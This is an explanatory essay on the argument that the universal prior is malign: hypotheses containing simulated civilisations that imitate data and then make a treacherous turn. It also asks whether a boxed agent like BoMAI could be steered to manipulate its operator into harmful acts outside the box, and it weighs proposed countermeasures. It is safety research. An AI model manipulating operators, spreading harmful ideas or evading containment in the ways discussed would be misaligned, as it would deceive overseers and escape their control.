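The physics can be simpler than ours because any universe with intelligent life will do. The readout rule can be simple because the inhabitants look for the simplest places and write there. The last two terms are probabilities converted into bits, not parts of the program's text, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. If one civilisation in a thousand attempts to influence the prior, the attempt term is about 10 bits. A civilisation could even decide by lottery, and a 1% chance of making the attempt would add only about 7 bits. The target term comes from the chance that the civilisation imitates this camera and not some other data stream.

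A reader of Mikulik's post objected that the target term must be enormous. To deceive the users of one camera, the reasoners have to single out that camera, and that takes all the information in the intended hypothesis. The malign hypothesis would then contain everything in the intended one, plus a description of a civilisation.

Christiano replied that the reasoners choose only among the data streams worth influencing. If one stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, ignoring the rest saves them $\log_2 10^{15}$, or about 50 bits.

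To see what this reply achieves, suppose that the reasoners pick targets in proportion to the weights of the intended hypotheses, but discard every stream they don't care about. Let $f$ be the fraction of the weight that remains. Discarding the rest multiplies the probability of each remaining stream by $1/f$, so

$$\text{target} = \text{physics} + \text{pointer} - \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

The difference between the two hypotheses is therefore

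$$L_{\text{malign}} - L_{\text{intended}} = \text{simpler physics} + \text{readout} + \text{attempt} - \log_2\frac{1}{f}$$

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Cohen observed that the bits needed to point to the camera cancel when the malign hypothesis is compared with the intended one. The bits needed for the random events that the camera records cancel too, because the reasoners can predict those events no better than the intended hypothesis can. The malign hypothesis therefore has more prior weight if ignoring streams that don't matter saves more bits than it takes to get a civilisation to write in the right place.

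### Where the saving comes from

Part of the saving comes from targeting important decisions. A civilisation that wants influence has no reason to imitate a weather station that nobody consults, so it can put all its effort into streams that inform large decisions. Xu guesses that one in a thousand of the decisions people make with a universal prior is important, which saves about 10 bits.

The rest comes from what Christiano calls the anthropic update. An anthropic argument draws conclusions from the fact that an observer is in a particular position. The reasoners suppose that someone is running their universe as a hypothesis in a universal prior, because otherwise their messages would have no effect outside it. They can therefore ignore every universe in which nobody uses such a prior, as well as users whose prior gives the reasoners' universe very little weight.

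That last condition concerns the choice of programming language. The inhabitants of a universe can work out which languages give their universe a short description, and then target only people who define the prior with one of them. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable language, which would save the reasoners 20 to 30 bits. In a story Christiano wrote to illustrate the argument, about one civilisation in a million uses Turing machines to define the prior.

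No theory determines which language is right, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the choice as a long-standing open question with "no answer" in sight. Enough data would normally outweigh the effect of this choice. But a successful malign hypothesis predicts the same data as the intended one until the treacherous turn, so until then it keeps any advantage the language gives it.

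As a countermeasure, Xu suggests that the users could let some very precise historical data determine the language, so that a civilisation would have to simulate that history in detail to know which language the users had chosen. This would remove the 20 to 30 bits, provided that such simulations are difficult and the civilisations don't coordinate.

The intended hypothesis gets no such saving, because it describes the laws of physics and a location without using the fact that the signal from that location feeds a predictor. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth explains that he came to take the argument more seriously because the universal prior has no bias toward worlds in which some agent is computing the predictions. Any real predictor is part of the world it predicts, so the prior leaves out a fact that its users know and the reasoners can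 exploit. Wyeth still has many reservations, and one commenter on his post expects the argument to fail at some step once somebody tries to formalise it.

In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy attributes the problem to what she calls bridge rules. An agent that explains its own inputs needs a theory of the world and a bridge rule that connects the world to those inputs. For the intended hypothesis, the bridge rule is the long pointer to a sensor. Simulators can instead write the agent's inputs into the simplest parts of their universe that they control, so their hypothesis needs only a short rule. Kosoy thinks the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations of its own inputs, whether or not it uses Solomonoff's prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi likewise argues that a more general argument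 can be made without Solomonoff's prior.

### A worked example

This table compares the intended hypothesis for the camera with a malign one, for two values of the saving. All the bit counts are invented.

| Cost in bits (invented) | Intended | Malign, saving of 50 bits | Malign, saving of 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| Pointer to the camera | 250 | – | – |
| Readout rule | – | 20 | 20 |
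| Chance that a civilisation tries | – | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that it picks this camera | – | 350 | 300 |
| Total | 400 | 410 | 360 |

If the saving is 50 bits, the intended hypothesis is 10 bits shorter and has about a thousand times the weight of the malign one. If the saving is 100 bits, the malign hypothesis is 40 bits shorter and has about a trillion times the weight of the intended one.

A longer pointer doesn't change the comparison. If it took 500 bits to single out the camera instead of 250, the reasoners would also need 250 more bits to pick it as their target, so all three totals would rise by the same amount. The saving only has to exceed the 60 bits for the simpler physics, the readout rule and the attempt. If these three items took 110 bits, even the larger saving would leave the malign hypothesis 10 bits behind.

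Nobody has measured these quantities, but Xu has estimated how many bytes it takes to specify a universe with intelligent life. He used results from code golf, in which programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task. The shortest versions of the Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language, and he uses the smallest because the reasoners can aim at languages that suit them. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for a readout rule. The total is about 16 bytes, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

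The size of the starting pattern is the weakest of these figures. Eight bytes can describe an 8-by-8 block of cells, and Xu supports the guess by pointing to small patterns that grow forever or copy themselves. But copying falls far short of intelligence, and no one has shown that a block of this size produces it.

A range of 10 to 1,000 bytes is 80 to 8,000 bits. Xu's explicit estimates of the saving, for language and importance, total only 30 to 40 bits, which is below even the lower end. The argument needs a much larger saving from the other things the reasoners can ignore, such as universes without observers and observers who never invent the universal prior. Xu thinks there is plenty of room for this, because the data behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, and specifying a universe with life takes very little of that. But the intended hypothesis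 has to account for the same data, so the large total doesn't show that the malign hypothesis is shorter, even though a civilisation would add little to its length. Xu acknowledges that this part of his estimate has "cart-horse issues".

### How large a share?

Christiano found it plausible that simulated reasoners together hold more than one part in a million or one part in a billion of the weight, conditional on the prior doing anything interesting. This is a guess, and it corresponds to a penalty of 20 to 30 bits. At 80 bits, the lower end of Xu's range, a single universe containing such reasoners would hold about one part in $10^{24}$.

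Christiano called even one in a billion "absurdly high", because he expected the share to grow as data came in. Let $p$ be the universal prior and let $q$ be the distribution of data streams that feed important decisions made with $p$. Suppose that reasoners with a share $c$ of the prior manage to predict exactly as $q$ does. After the data $x$, Bayes' rule gives them the share $c\,q(x)/p(x)$. Averaged over the streams in $q$, the logarithm of this share is

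$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log_2 \frac{c\,q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = \log_2 c + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \ \ge\ \log_2 c$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the relative entropy between $q$ and $p$, which is never negative. So averaged over all the important uses of the prior, the reasoners' share does not shrink on this logarithmic scale, and it grows to the extent that the prior as a whole predicts those streams worse than $q$ does.

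This result doesn't establish that the reasoners end up with most of the weight, which still depends on the comparison of bits. The average covers every important stream in every universe, and the intended hypothesis may do better for one particular camera. The inequality also allows the share to stay at one in a billion forever, which happens if the prior already predicts as well as $q$. The calculation assumes that the reasoners know $q$, although they would need a vast amount of computation even to approximate it.

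Christiano also argues from incentives that their share must be large. If few civilisations tried to influence the prior, each attempt would bring a great deal of influence, so more civilisations would try, until the manipulators held most of the weight and further attempts were no longer worthwhile. The conclusion follows only if influencing the prior takes them few resources and enough of them want to do it. Mikulik finds some effect of this kind plausible but doubts that the reasoners would want this influence. Hardly anyone would ever act on the exact universal prior, so a civilisation that realised this would have little reason to use resources on manipulating it.

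Xu argues that civilisations with opposing goals may not cancel each other out, because prior weight falls so steeply with description length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Even if a hundred universes had equal weight, each could try to interfere with a probability of 1%, so that usually only one or two would.

Mikulik and Xu both defend a more modest conclusion than Christiano's. Mikulik's only premise is that, for some strings, specifying a reasoner who decides to produce the string takes fewer bits than specifying the string's intended generator. The prior probability of those strings then comes mainly from reasoners. He thinks such strings very likely exist but doubts that they are the majority. Xu similarly describes the argument as closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all universes, because it needs only one universe whose inhabitants want to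 influence ours. That universe must still be simple compared with every other program that predicts equally well.

### A harmless program with the same advantage

The simulated reasoners have another competitor besides the intended hypothesis. Cohen pointed out that a program could carry out the anthropic update without simulating anyone. It would sample data streams from the universal prior, keep only those that matter to important decisions, and print one of them. This program would get the same saving as the reasoners but would have no aims and make no treacherous turn. Christiano accepted that if it had clearly more weight than the reasoners, they would control at most a tiny fraction of important predictions.

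Christiano anticipates a competitor of this kind in his original post. A program that uses the universal prior has to contain a description of that prior, including an interpreter for its language. He expects this description to take more bits than it takes to specify the simplest universes in the same language, whose inhabitants can work out the prior for themselves. Cohen thinks a civilisation involves a similar overhead. Universes that produce intelligent life must support general computation, so he expects simple computations to arise in them at least as readily as life.

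During their exchange, Cohen gave numbers:

| Step | Cohen's estimate | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners emerge | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The program's output has not yet begun | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly where to write | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important streams | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide on a treacherous turn | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| The harmless program, in total | 30 bits | 18–100 |

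The five steps for the reasoners add up to 96 bits, 66 more than the harmless program needs. If these estimates were right, the harmless program would have about $10^{20}$ times the weight. Cohen gave each range as a 50% interval for what he would estimate after an hour's thought, so the numbers mainly show which steps he thinks need the most bits.

Christiano objected to the comparison. The harmless program has to search through many universes for important predictions. A malign hypothesis could include a similar search, but for some conspicuous pattern that an advanced civilisation could build to attract the search. It would then not need separate bits for most of the steps in Cohen's list. Christiano thinks "a pattern that someone built to be found" is easier to specify than "a prediction that matters", and he couldn't think of a harmless program without a simpler malign counterpart. Cohen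 agreed that the search would save the reasoners many bits, and tentatively thought the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Christiano had said in an earlier discussion that "the entire game is in the constants". A difference of 10 bits in either direction changes the ratio of weights by a factor of a thousand, and neither of them had a way to measure it.

### Predicting a person

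The data a boxed agent must predict include the text and scores that a human operator types. Xu compares four programs that could predict someone's typing. The first simulates the person and their surroundings, the second the whole Earth, the third the whole universe from its beginning, and the fourth a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Simulating the whole universe may take a shorter program than simulating the Earth, because the early universe was simpler than the Earth is. The fourth program may be the shortest of all if the different universe has simpler laws than ours and the person is easier to find in its inhabitants' simulation than in the real world.

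Wei Dai raised a related possibility for BoMAI in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. The prior in that draft penalised slow programs, which put an exact simulation of physics at a disadvantage, so the agent would probably need a faster way to predict the operator. Dai compared a program that contains a fast prediction algorithm, written out in full, with one that contains an alien superintelligence that has a reason to predict the operator and invents the same algorithm. He thought the program with the alien might be shorter, because an efficient algorithm for predicting a human mind could take a great many bits to write out.

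He illustrated this with a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence with a goal that requires the journey. A program that listed the solution to every engineering problem along the way would also work, but it would be much longer than the code for an intelligence that could find those solutions.

Cohen replied that if a fast approximation of physics exists, it probably has a mathematical description shorter than an instruction to run the Game of Life and use whatever its inhabitants come up with. Dai doubted that such a general shortcut exists. He expected many separate tricks for predicting human minds, which a superintelligence could discover but which would take up a lot of space in a program.

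Dai's argument requires only a method of prediction that is much longer than the shortest mind that could invent it, so it works without the anthropic update or the saving from unimportant streams. That requirement can be met only if the agent's prior rules out or penalises exact simulation, because a prior that ignores running time already includes a short program that predicts the operator by simulating physics in full and locating the room.

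## Could simulated reasoners know how to influence a prediction?

For Christiano's argument to work, the simulated reasoners must predict a camera or an operator well and also write that prediction wherever their program takes its output from. In a 2021 response to Christiano's post, Cohen argued that they could not know where that is or what effect their writing would have. He concluded that malign hypotheses do not make up most of the prior.

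### The write-only tape

Cohen pictures each hypothesis as a Turing machine with an input tape of random bits, work tapes and an output tape. The simulated universe and its inhabitants are a pattern on the work tapes. The machine never reads the output tape, so nothing on that tape can affect the universe. The inhabitants could discover every law of their physics and still have no evidence about which of their actions, if any, puts a bit on the output tape.

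Simplicity doesn't help the simulated reasoners work out how to influence the output either. Swapping a machine's output instructions, so that it writes 0 wherever it used to write 1, produces a machine that is exactly as simple and whose inhabitants live identical lives. Cohen also sees no reason to expect the output to come from a conspicuous place, because the instructions for the output tape are independent of the instructions that run the universe.

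He later gave the example of a small machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and one input tape, all with binary symbols. It can face 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 situations. In each, it might write 0, write 1 or write nothing, which makes $3^{80}$, about $10^{38}$, possible sets of output instructions. Inhabitants who knew everything else about the machine would still have to guess among these. A cleverer civilisation would guess no better, since it would have nothing to learn from.

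The inhabitants know that they exist. If they assume that someone is running many programs to predict some data and dropping the ones that fail, then their output has presumably matched the data so far. Cohen thinks it would be sensible for them to carry on as normal. A deliberate false prediction would end their simulation, and he expects that more of them would want their world to continue than would end it for one chance at influence elsewhere.

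Cohen also doubts that influence would be easy. A program with a lot of posterior weight is probably one of the simplest that print the data. If the data came from a simple region of its universe, an even simpler program could probably have printed them. So the inhabitants should expect the output to depend on complicated parts of their universe, such as their society, which a few enthusiasts working in isolation could not influence enough to change the output. The best plan Cohen could think of for himself was to make his own world work the way he would like observers to believe worlds work, for instance by showing that virtue is rewarded.

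Imitating some other data stream makes sense only if the machine hasn't printed anything yet. Cohen expects most simple machines to start printing long before life evolves, and a machine that waits for a civilisation needs extra instructions to recognise one. A programmer could build a universe whose inhabitants hold the right beliefs about the output tape, but specifying those beliefs would lengthen the program, and the hypothesis would lose the advantage of getting its reasoners from simple physics.

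### Christiano's civilisation

Christiano replied that his original post had been unclear and told a story to make it more concrete. In the story, our civilisation has spread through the universe and discovered that the universe's physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. It has also simulated vast numbers of other civilisations, so it knows what kinds of computer they use to define simplicity. To people in the story, a small Turing machine looks like something computer scientists would come up with rather than something deeply meaningful, so they wonder whether they exist only in the thoughts of someone reasoning about a universal prior.

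They devote a tiny share of their resources to that possibility, which still comes to a billion billion years of effort. They list the ways a machine like theirs might produce output. Most are beyond their control, for example because the machine would have started printing long ago. But some output rules print nothing until very late, or until something happens that never occurs naturally. So they carry out extreme high-energy experiments, build structures large enough for a simple rule to detect, and set up huge numbers of cameras. They use all of these to write out the data they have chosen to imitate, and they never find out whether any of it worked.

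In the story, the inhabitants can't know the output rule. Christiano answers that the intended hypothesis also needs an output rule, which happens to read a particular camera on Earth, and that whoever built the camera did nothing to make that rule simple. He supposed, arbitrarily, that a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of all output rules read the camera and a fraction $2^{-600}$ read the highest-energy events in the universe. A civilisation that controlled those events would then control $2^{400}$ times the weight of the rules that read the camera.

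Christiano made the same point with the Game of Life. If our physics were the Game of Life, the data on a hard drive would be a scattered pattern of cells moving across the grid, and a program would need many instructions to find and decode it. An advanced civilisation could make a single cell display the same data over successive steps, and could also write the data in many other places. Christiano challenged Cohen to name a rule for reading the camera for which Christiano couldn't describe a simpler rule that a civilisation could exploit.

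Cohen replied that the bits for singling out the camera cancel, so the figure that matters is the absolute number of bits needed to get a prediction out. With Christiano's illustrative numbers this would be 600 bits, and the 400-bit lead over the camera's rules would be irrelevant. Cohen's own estimate was much lower, starting at 40 bits and falling to 25 during the discussion.

The symmetry between 0 and 1 matters less than it first seemed. Suppose the data so far are 010 and the civilisation wants the users to expect a 1 next, so it writes 0101. A machine with swapped instructions prints 1010, which is wrong from the first bit, so that hypothesis has lost its weight before the important prediction. The machines that remain print the 1 that the civilisation wanted. The uncertainty adds a one-bit penalty to the malign hypothesis, and Christiano pointed out that the intended hypothesis has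 the same penalty.

Cohen fully agreed for the case where the inhabitants know what their machine has printed so far. For the case where they don't, he eventually withdrew the claim that they are totally ignorant. They can assume that the output is simple relative to their universe, so writing a certain 1,000-bit string somewhere makes that string slightly more likely to appear in the output. He still considered this influence extremely limited and imprecise.

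They also disagreed about motive. Christiano had suggested that a civilisation could save resources by making the attempt with only 1% probability. Cohen compared this to someone who finds a $100 pair of shoes too expensive and so buys it with 1% probability. The expected price falls to $1, but the chance of getting the shoes falls to 1%. Christiano replied that influence is not proportional to weight. If the reasoners have 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis, they hold 99.9% of the posterior weight between the two. If they halve their chance of trying, they have 500 times the weight and still hold 99.8%. This works only if they start with much more weight than the intended hypothesis and have no serious competitors.

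Cohen's warning that a false prediction would be suicidal assumes that someone is running the simulation. Christiano instead imagines a decision-maker reasoning abstractly about what the universal prior would predict, so nobody would be switched off because of a wrong bit. This creates a difficulty for Christiano's argument, because the civilisation's choices must then be correlated with the conclusions of someone who never observes it. He acknowledged that if no civilisation acts on such a correlation, "the whole argument breaks down".

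By the end, Christiano was mainly uncertain whether any advanced civilisation would want to influence a prediction, and he and Cohen still disagreed mostly about the comparison with Cohen's harmless program. Cohen's objection establishes that the reasoners lose weight by having to guess, but not that they lose more than they save.

### Studying a prior that nobody can compute

Even reasoners who could write to the output would need to know whose decisions they were influencing. Christiano and Xu describe civilisations that search through simulated universes for people who use the universal prior. The blogger nostalgebraist objected in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that this search can't find any such people. The universal prior is uncomputable, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no scientist or AI system could use such a prior.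 A civilisation inside a Turing machine can't use it either, and can't simulate anyone who does.

A simulated reasoner could find people who use an approximation of the universal prior. But its behaviour contributes to the exact prior, and someone would have to show that it also affects the approximation. The blogger gives two reasons for doubt.

One obstacle is delay. If the approximation gives any weight to the civilisation's own program, then a simulation of the approximation's users contains a computer that runs a copy of the civilisation. The simulation also includes many unrelated galaxies, so the copy runs more slowly than the original. Suppose it is a million times slower, and the users read their prediction from what the civilisation writes in its year 1,000. The original civilisation won't see this in its simulation until its year one billion, which is too late to affect what it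 wrote in year 1,000.

The other concerns speed. A prediction method that people would use in practice has to favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is very slow. So the reasoners could influence only the exact prior, but the only users they could study are those of practical methods.

One participant in the discussion replied that the reasoners could influence a prediction without a complete simulation. Similarly, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and exploit this without building a copy of the government. The participant argued that the reasoners would also use shortcuts, and proposed assuming, as an idealisation, that their approximation is good.

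In response, nostalgebraist pointed out that a small error can sometimes change the behaviour of a whole system. For example, a model of airflow that leaves out the thin layer of air next to a wing gets the forces on the wing wrong, however thin the layer is. In the malign-prior argument, each approximation contains civilisations that use a cruder approximation, and so on. Nobody has worked out whether the errors stay small. The other commenter answered that chess programs face a similar regress, since each player has to think about the other's thinking, and that some programs play quite well while assuming random moves at the deeper levels.

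The commenters also discussed handling the regress formally with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what a program will do, even when the program consults the oracle about itself. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering randomly where necessary. One worry is that a civilisation trying to send a message through such a system would produce only noise. If the civilisation does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is a coin toss. But if only two of $2^{100}$ possible actions are consistent with the predictions about them, the oracle's answer narrows the choice by 99 bits. Both sides agreed that settling this would take a formal model, and nobody had one.

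One can also avoid the uncomputability by changing the prior to include only programs shorter than some length, each run for a fixed number of steps. If both limits are high enough, the prior still includes universes with civilisations in them. But one commenter noted that such programs would contribute exactly nothing to any approximation people could run, because nobody could run them long enough for their inhabitants to evolve and write a message. They would matter only to a user with far more computing power.

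Another commenter thought the objection was basically correct, but that it shows "the hypothetical is confused" and not that the argument is wrong. On this view, whether an uncomputable prior is malign depends on how its user got access to it. I think this reading is right, because Christiano's conclusion is about a user with the exact prior, and the reasoners' task depends on what they can find out about that user.

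### A predictor that leaves itself out

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument for a different reason. He thought that if the universal prior gives real weight to a simulation whose creators will interfere, perhaps its users should take that possibility seriously too, in which case there is no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he explains that conversations at a conference, especially with Sam Eisenstat, partly changed his mind. The universal prior has no bias toward worlds that contain the predictor. It allows the data to come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so picking out a sensor attached to a robot or a brain takes extra bits. Simulators who care only about decision-makers avoid most of them.

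Kosoy illustrates the effect with a story in which wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being understands the world's laws but can't explain why it is the summoned being and not, say, a milkmaid. Then it works out that many simple universes contain civilisations with a motive to simulate exactly its point of view. The simulation hypothesis would explain why it has that point of view, though nothing else about the world, and the being starts to serve the simulators. A milkmaid in the same world would have much less reason to believe in them.

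According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), how exposed a predictor is depends on how it models its own sensors. A predictor that is very unsure how its cameras work may consider the hypothesis that they are simulated. A future AI in our own universe could also run many simulations of the predictor to influence it, and a commenter on Wyeth's post adds that this AI could reuse records of the data people once fed the predictor. Such an AI would know far more about the predictor than the civilisation in Christiano's story would.

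Leaving the predictor out of the world also weakens Solomonoff's guarantee of accuracy, which covers only computable sources. A world whose events depend on an exact universal predictor isn't computable. One reviewer of Xu's post gives the example of a machine that holds a copy of the predictor and always does the opposite of what it predicts. The reviewer concludes that malign hypotheses can keep their influence only in particular environments, such as those where predictions affect the data, because enough data would defeat them in any computable world.

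Wyeth was also responding to an argument by Wei Dai. Suppose that the simulators' universe has the same laws as the predictor's but different starting conditions, and that the simulators build a trillion physical replicas of the predictor's planet, with hidden machines that can intervene. With $K$ for description length, the two kinds of hypothesis cost

$$L_{\text{real}} = K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{start}) + K(\text{pointer to planet})$$

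$$L_{\text{replica}} = K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{other start}) + K(\text{pointer to replica})$$

The simulators and their technology add no length to the program, because they develop from the starting conditions. Dai thought each replica would have about as much weight as the real planet, so the replicas together would outweigh it.

According to Wyeth, a trillion replicas have roughly the same total weight as one, because picking out one replica among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which divides its weight by about a trillion. The hypothesis also has to specify when the simulators intervene. They would choose pivotal moments, which Wyeth expects to have short descriptions. Few moments can have short descriptions (fewer than about a million can have one under 20 bits), so pivotal moments must become rarer, and a predictor that keeps seeing no intervention should eventually learn that it isn't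 in this kind of simulation. Wyeth admits that this could take many years and that the risk is greatest around important decisions.

He also argues that the advantage from leaving out the predictor can't be very large. The intended hypothesis could use the laws of the simulators' universe just to define intelligence, then use that definition to find the real predictor. This would make the intended hypothesis longer by roughly the length of those laws, which the malign hypothesis has to include anyway.

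Several obstacles remain for the simulators. Their universe has to

- be simple to describe;
- produce intelligent life without explicit instructions, since a program that contained a definition of intelligence could use it to point to the real predictor directly;
- do so fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may need many bits;
- contain a civilisation that cares a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake;
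- supply enough computing power for the simulations;
- perhaps coordinate with other simulators, which may be hard for them to reason about.

The predictor's universe must be computable and preferably simple, and the predictor must be able to reason about the simulators. The obstacle about late times particularly affects Christiano's story, because his civilisation relies on output rules that start extremely late. Unlike a round number such as $10^{100}$, an arbitrary time of that size has no short description.

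Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he is unsure whether the question matters outside theory. The debate has moved slowly since his April 2025 post. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, last revised in February 2026, lists no newer post.

### Which objections protect a boxed agent?

Cohen's objection about the output tape also applies to BoMAI, whose world-models are Turing machines with a separate output tape too. But BoMAI's world-models also have a tape for the agent's actions. If the physics of a simulated universe depended on that tape, its inhabitants could see the messages that the agent had sent to the operator. This would give them evidence about the agent, which Cohen's inhabitants lacked because their only input was random. The inhabitants of BoMAI's world-models still couldn't see their own output, so they would have to guess how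 to write to it.

The uncomputability objection depends on whether the agent is ideal or practical. The safety theorem is about an ideal BoMAI that nobody could run, and a simulated civilisation could at best reason about it approximately. If approximate reasoning isn't enough to influence it, the ideal agent is safe from manipulation with or without a box. A civilisation could simulate a practical version, but that version might never run the slow programs in which civilisations arise. If *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* is right that the argument doesn't need Solomonoff's prior, uncomputability alone can't protect a practical agent.

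Some critics expect a sophisticated user to notice the danger and refuse to be manipulated. In the discussion of nostalgebraist's post, someone suggested that civilisations that all reason alike would leave the prior alone, since each would otherwise be a victim of the others. That protects only users who reason this way. BoMAI does not examine why its top model makes the predictions it does, so it treats a malign hypothesis simply as a belief about what the operator will do.

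The sealed room doesn't remove the advantage that simulation hypotheses get from embeddedness. BoMAI runs on a physical computer in the room, but its world-models receive actions as input from outside, and its prior gives no extra weight to worlds that contain the computer. The theorem's assumption that the true world is among the agent's world-models rules out the worst contradictions but doesn't remove this bias.

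The box is most directly relevant to the simulated reasoners' motive, which was Christiano's main doubt. The reasoners he describes choose their targets by how much the resulting decisions matter to them, and a boxed agent can affect the world only through what an operator does after the door opens.

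## Does boxing remove their reason to manipulate the agent?

Boxing removes the agent's own motive to influence the outside world, because its rewards are settled before the door opens. Simulated reasoners inside its world-model don't receive those rewards. They might care about what happens in a hospital or a laboratory a year later, and if they do, boxing doesn't remove their reason to manipulate the agent.

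Write $R(m)$ for the reward that message $m$ earns in the episode, $W(m)$ for what happens outside afterwards, and $U$ for how well an outcome suits the reasoners. The two then have different objectives:

$$\text{agent: } \max_m\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\nu}\left[R(m)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{reasoners: } \max_m\ \mathbb{E}\left[U(W(m))\right]$$

The box ensures that $R(m)$ doesn't depend on $W(m)$, but places no condition on $U$. The time horizons differ too. The agent's plan ends with the episode, but its world-model keeps running between episodes with unlimited memory, so a civilisation in that model could record every earlier message and plan for episodes far ahead.

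One participant in the 2019 discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* thought that most of BoMAI's safety came from how easily it could satisfy itself. Once it could reliably manipulate the operator into giving full marks, it would never attempt anything harder. Cohen disagreed and attributed the safety to the secure box. Neither explanation applies to the reasoners, because a perfect score is useless to them unless the message that earned it also changes something outside the box.

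### From a prediction to an act outside

Like the agent, the reasoners can reach the outside world only through the operator, and they must first get the agent to choose their message.

Cohen suggested sending an eminent cancer researcher into the room to ask for a research proposal. Suppose the reasoners in the top world-model favour a particular proposal. They predict a high score for it and lower scores for its rivals. The agent therefore displays the favoured proposal, and nobody tests the predictions about the rivals. The researcher finds the proposal convincing, gives it a high score and opens the door. Outside, the researcher raises money, hires staff and runs the experiment, and the consequences the reasoners wanted may follow months later.

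The agent sends the message it expects to score best, and the researcher follows up a promising idea, so this scenario doesn't require anyone to be hypnotised or threatened.

Any of these steps can fail. To use invented numbers, if a proposal convinces the researcher 50% of the time, the researcher carries out 40% of the convincing proposals, and 10% of those have the intended result, the plan succeeds 2% of the time. That may be reason enough to manipulate the agent if the prize is large, and the reasoners can try again as long as their hypothesis keeps its weight.

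### Wei Dai's worry about side effects

In 2019 Dai described a danger of this kind that doesn't require simulated reasoners. Manipulating the operator for a higher score might have large effects outside the box that the agent never aimed at. He put the probability above 90% that, with long enough episodes and answers, hypnosis or something like it would be the best way to earn reward. He was less concerned about literal hypnosis than about a world view that implied the operator should be generous to the AI, or a series of answers so insightful that the operator would want to share them.

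Dai feared that bad but very persuasive ideas would then spread. He thought a good future might depend on people or their successors solving certain moral and philosophical problems correctly, and that such ideas could permanently prevent them from doing so.

Cohen found it plausible that the agent's search for reward would make the operator "devoted" to BoMAI in some sense. But he argued that most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world, and that BoMAI would have no incentive to teach them how. His default view was that "with optimization pressure, surprising things happen, but without optimization pressure, surprising things don't". He compared the agent to the first nuclear reaction, which created unprecedented temperatures, so people were right to ask whether it would ignite the atmosphere. BoMAI might create unprecedented states of mind, and people should ask whether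 those are dangerous too, but nothing would select for states that harm the outside world.

Cohen said he and Dai agreed that a superintelligence trying to spread a disastrous idea would probably succeed. They disagreed about how likely it was to spread one by accident.

Cohen's default gives no reassurance if the agent's top world-model is a malign hypothesis, because a harmful effect would then no longer be an accident. Suppose that a thousand possible messages would each score about 0.9, and that one of them contains a harmful idea that would spread. If the agent's choice among them doesn't depend on their effects outside the box, it has a one in a thousand chance of sending the harmful one. If the top world-model contains reasoners who want the idea to spread, they can make their predictions favour that message, and the agent sends it every time. The agent still cares only about its score,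 but the reasoners inside its world-model are now searching for harmful effects.

Dai described almost exactly this case elsewhere in the discussion. An alien superintelligence inside the world-model would predict the operator's behaviour until it could make BoMAI display a message that took over the operator's mind, and would then take over our universe. Cohen's reply was about whether such a world-model could outweigh its competitors. He did not argue that the box would remove the aliens' motive.

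The same problem affects the plan to correct BoMAI by trial and error. Cohen and colleagues imagine a team that learns from one bad proposal, asks for another, and uses the next episode to ask for the best argument against it. Dai objected that if people keep patching the design after each manipulation, a catastrophic one becomes more likely. If 1% of possible manipulations were catastrophic, one incident would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and twenty would carry about 18%.

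That calculation treats each manipulation as a random draw, but the reasoners would pick the kind that suited them. If the same malign hypothesis ranks highest in both episodes, the same reasoners would also help select both the proposal and the argument against it, so the team would have no independent opinion of the proposal.

### Would a boxed agent be worth the trouble?

The box could still weaken the reasoners' motive by making success unlikely. An attempt is worthwhile to them if

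$$q\,S > C$$

where $q$ is the chance that the message changes events outside in the way they want, $S$ is the value of that change to them, and $C$ is the cost. The cost includes the computing power they use and any future influence they lose if a prediction proves false. By closing every channel except the operator, the box lowers $q$. Designers can take further measures to lower $q$ or $S$.

Keeping the stakes of each episode low limits the damage from a single message. But some episodes will matter more than others, and the reasoners can predict accurately until one of those comes along. They could also carry out a plan gradually, using each message to move the operators slightly in the same direction. The agent has no incentive to pursue such a plan, because most of the plan's benefits come after the current episode.

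Dai suggested limiting the length of answers and the number of interactions. Work on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, includes a similar idea. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) looked for ways to use oracles safely, because most designs give the system a motive to manipulate people through its answers. One of the two designs in the abstract posted with *Oracle paper* limits how much information the oracle can transmit.

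A 1,000-character message with 64 options per character can carry 6,000 bits, while a choice from a list of 1,024 prepared answers carries only 10. It would be hard to convey a new world view in 10 bits, but even one bit can answer a high-stakes question, such as whether a company should release an AI system. The short list is safer mainly because people wrote it, so the worst the reasoners can do is pick its most harmful entry.

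Designers could also screen the operators or watch them. Cohen proposed dividing the room so that a second operator could observe the first for signs of hypnosis and end the episode. This would discourage the agent from sending messages with visibly strange effects, since it loses reward when an episode ends early. It would do little against a harmful research proposal that looks sound, because an operator who believes it would behave like one who believes a good proposal.

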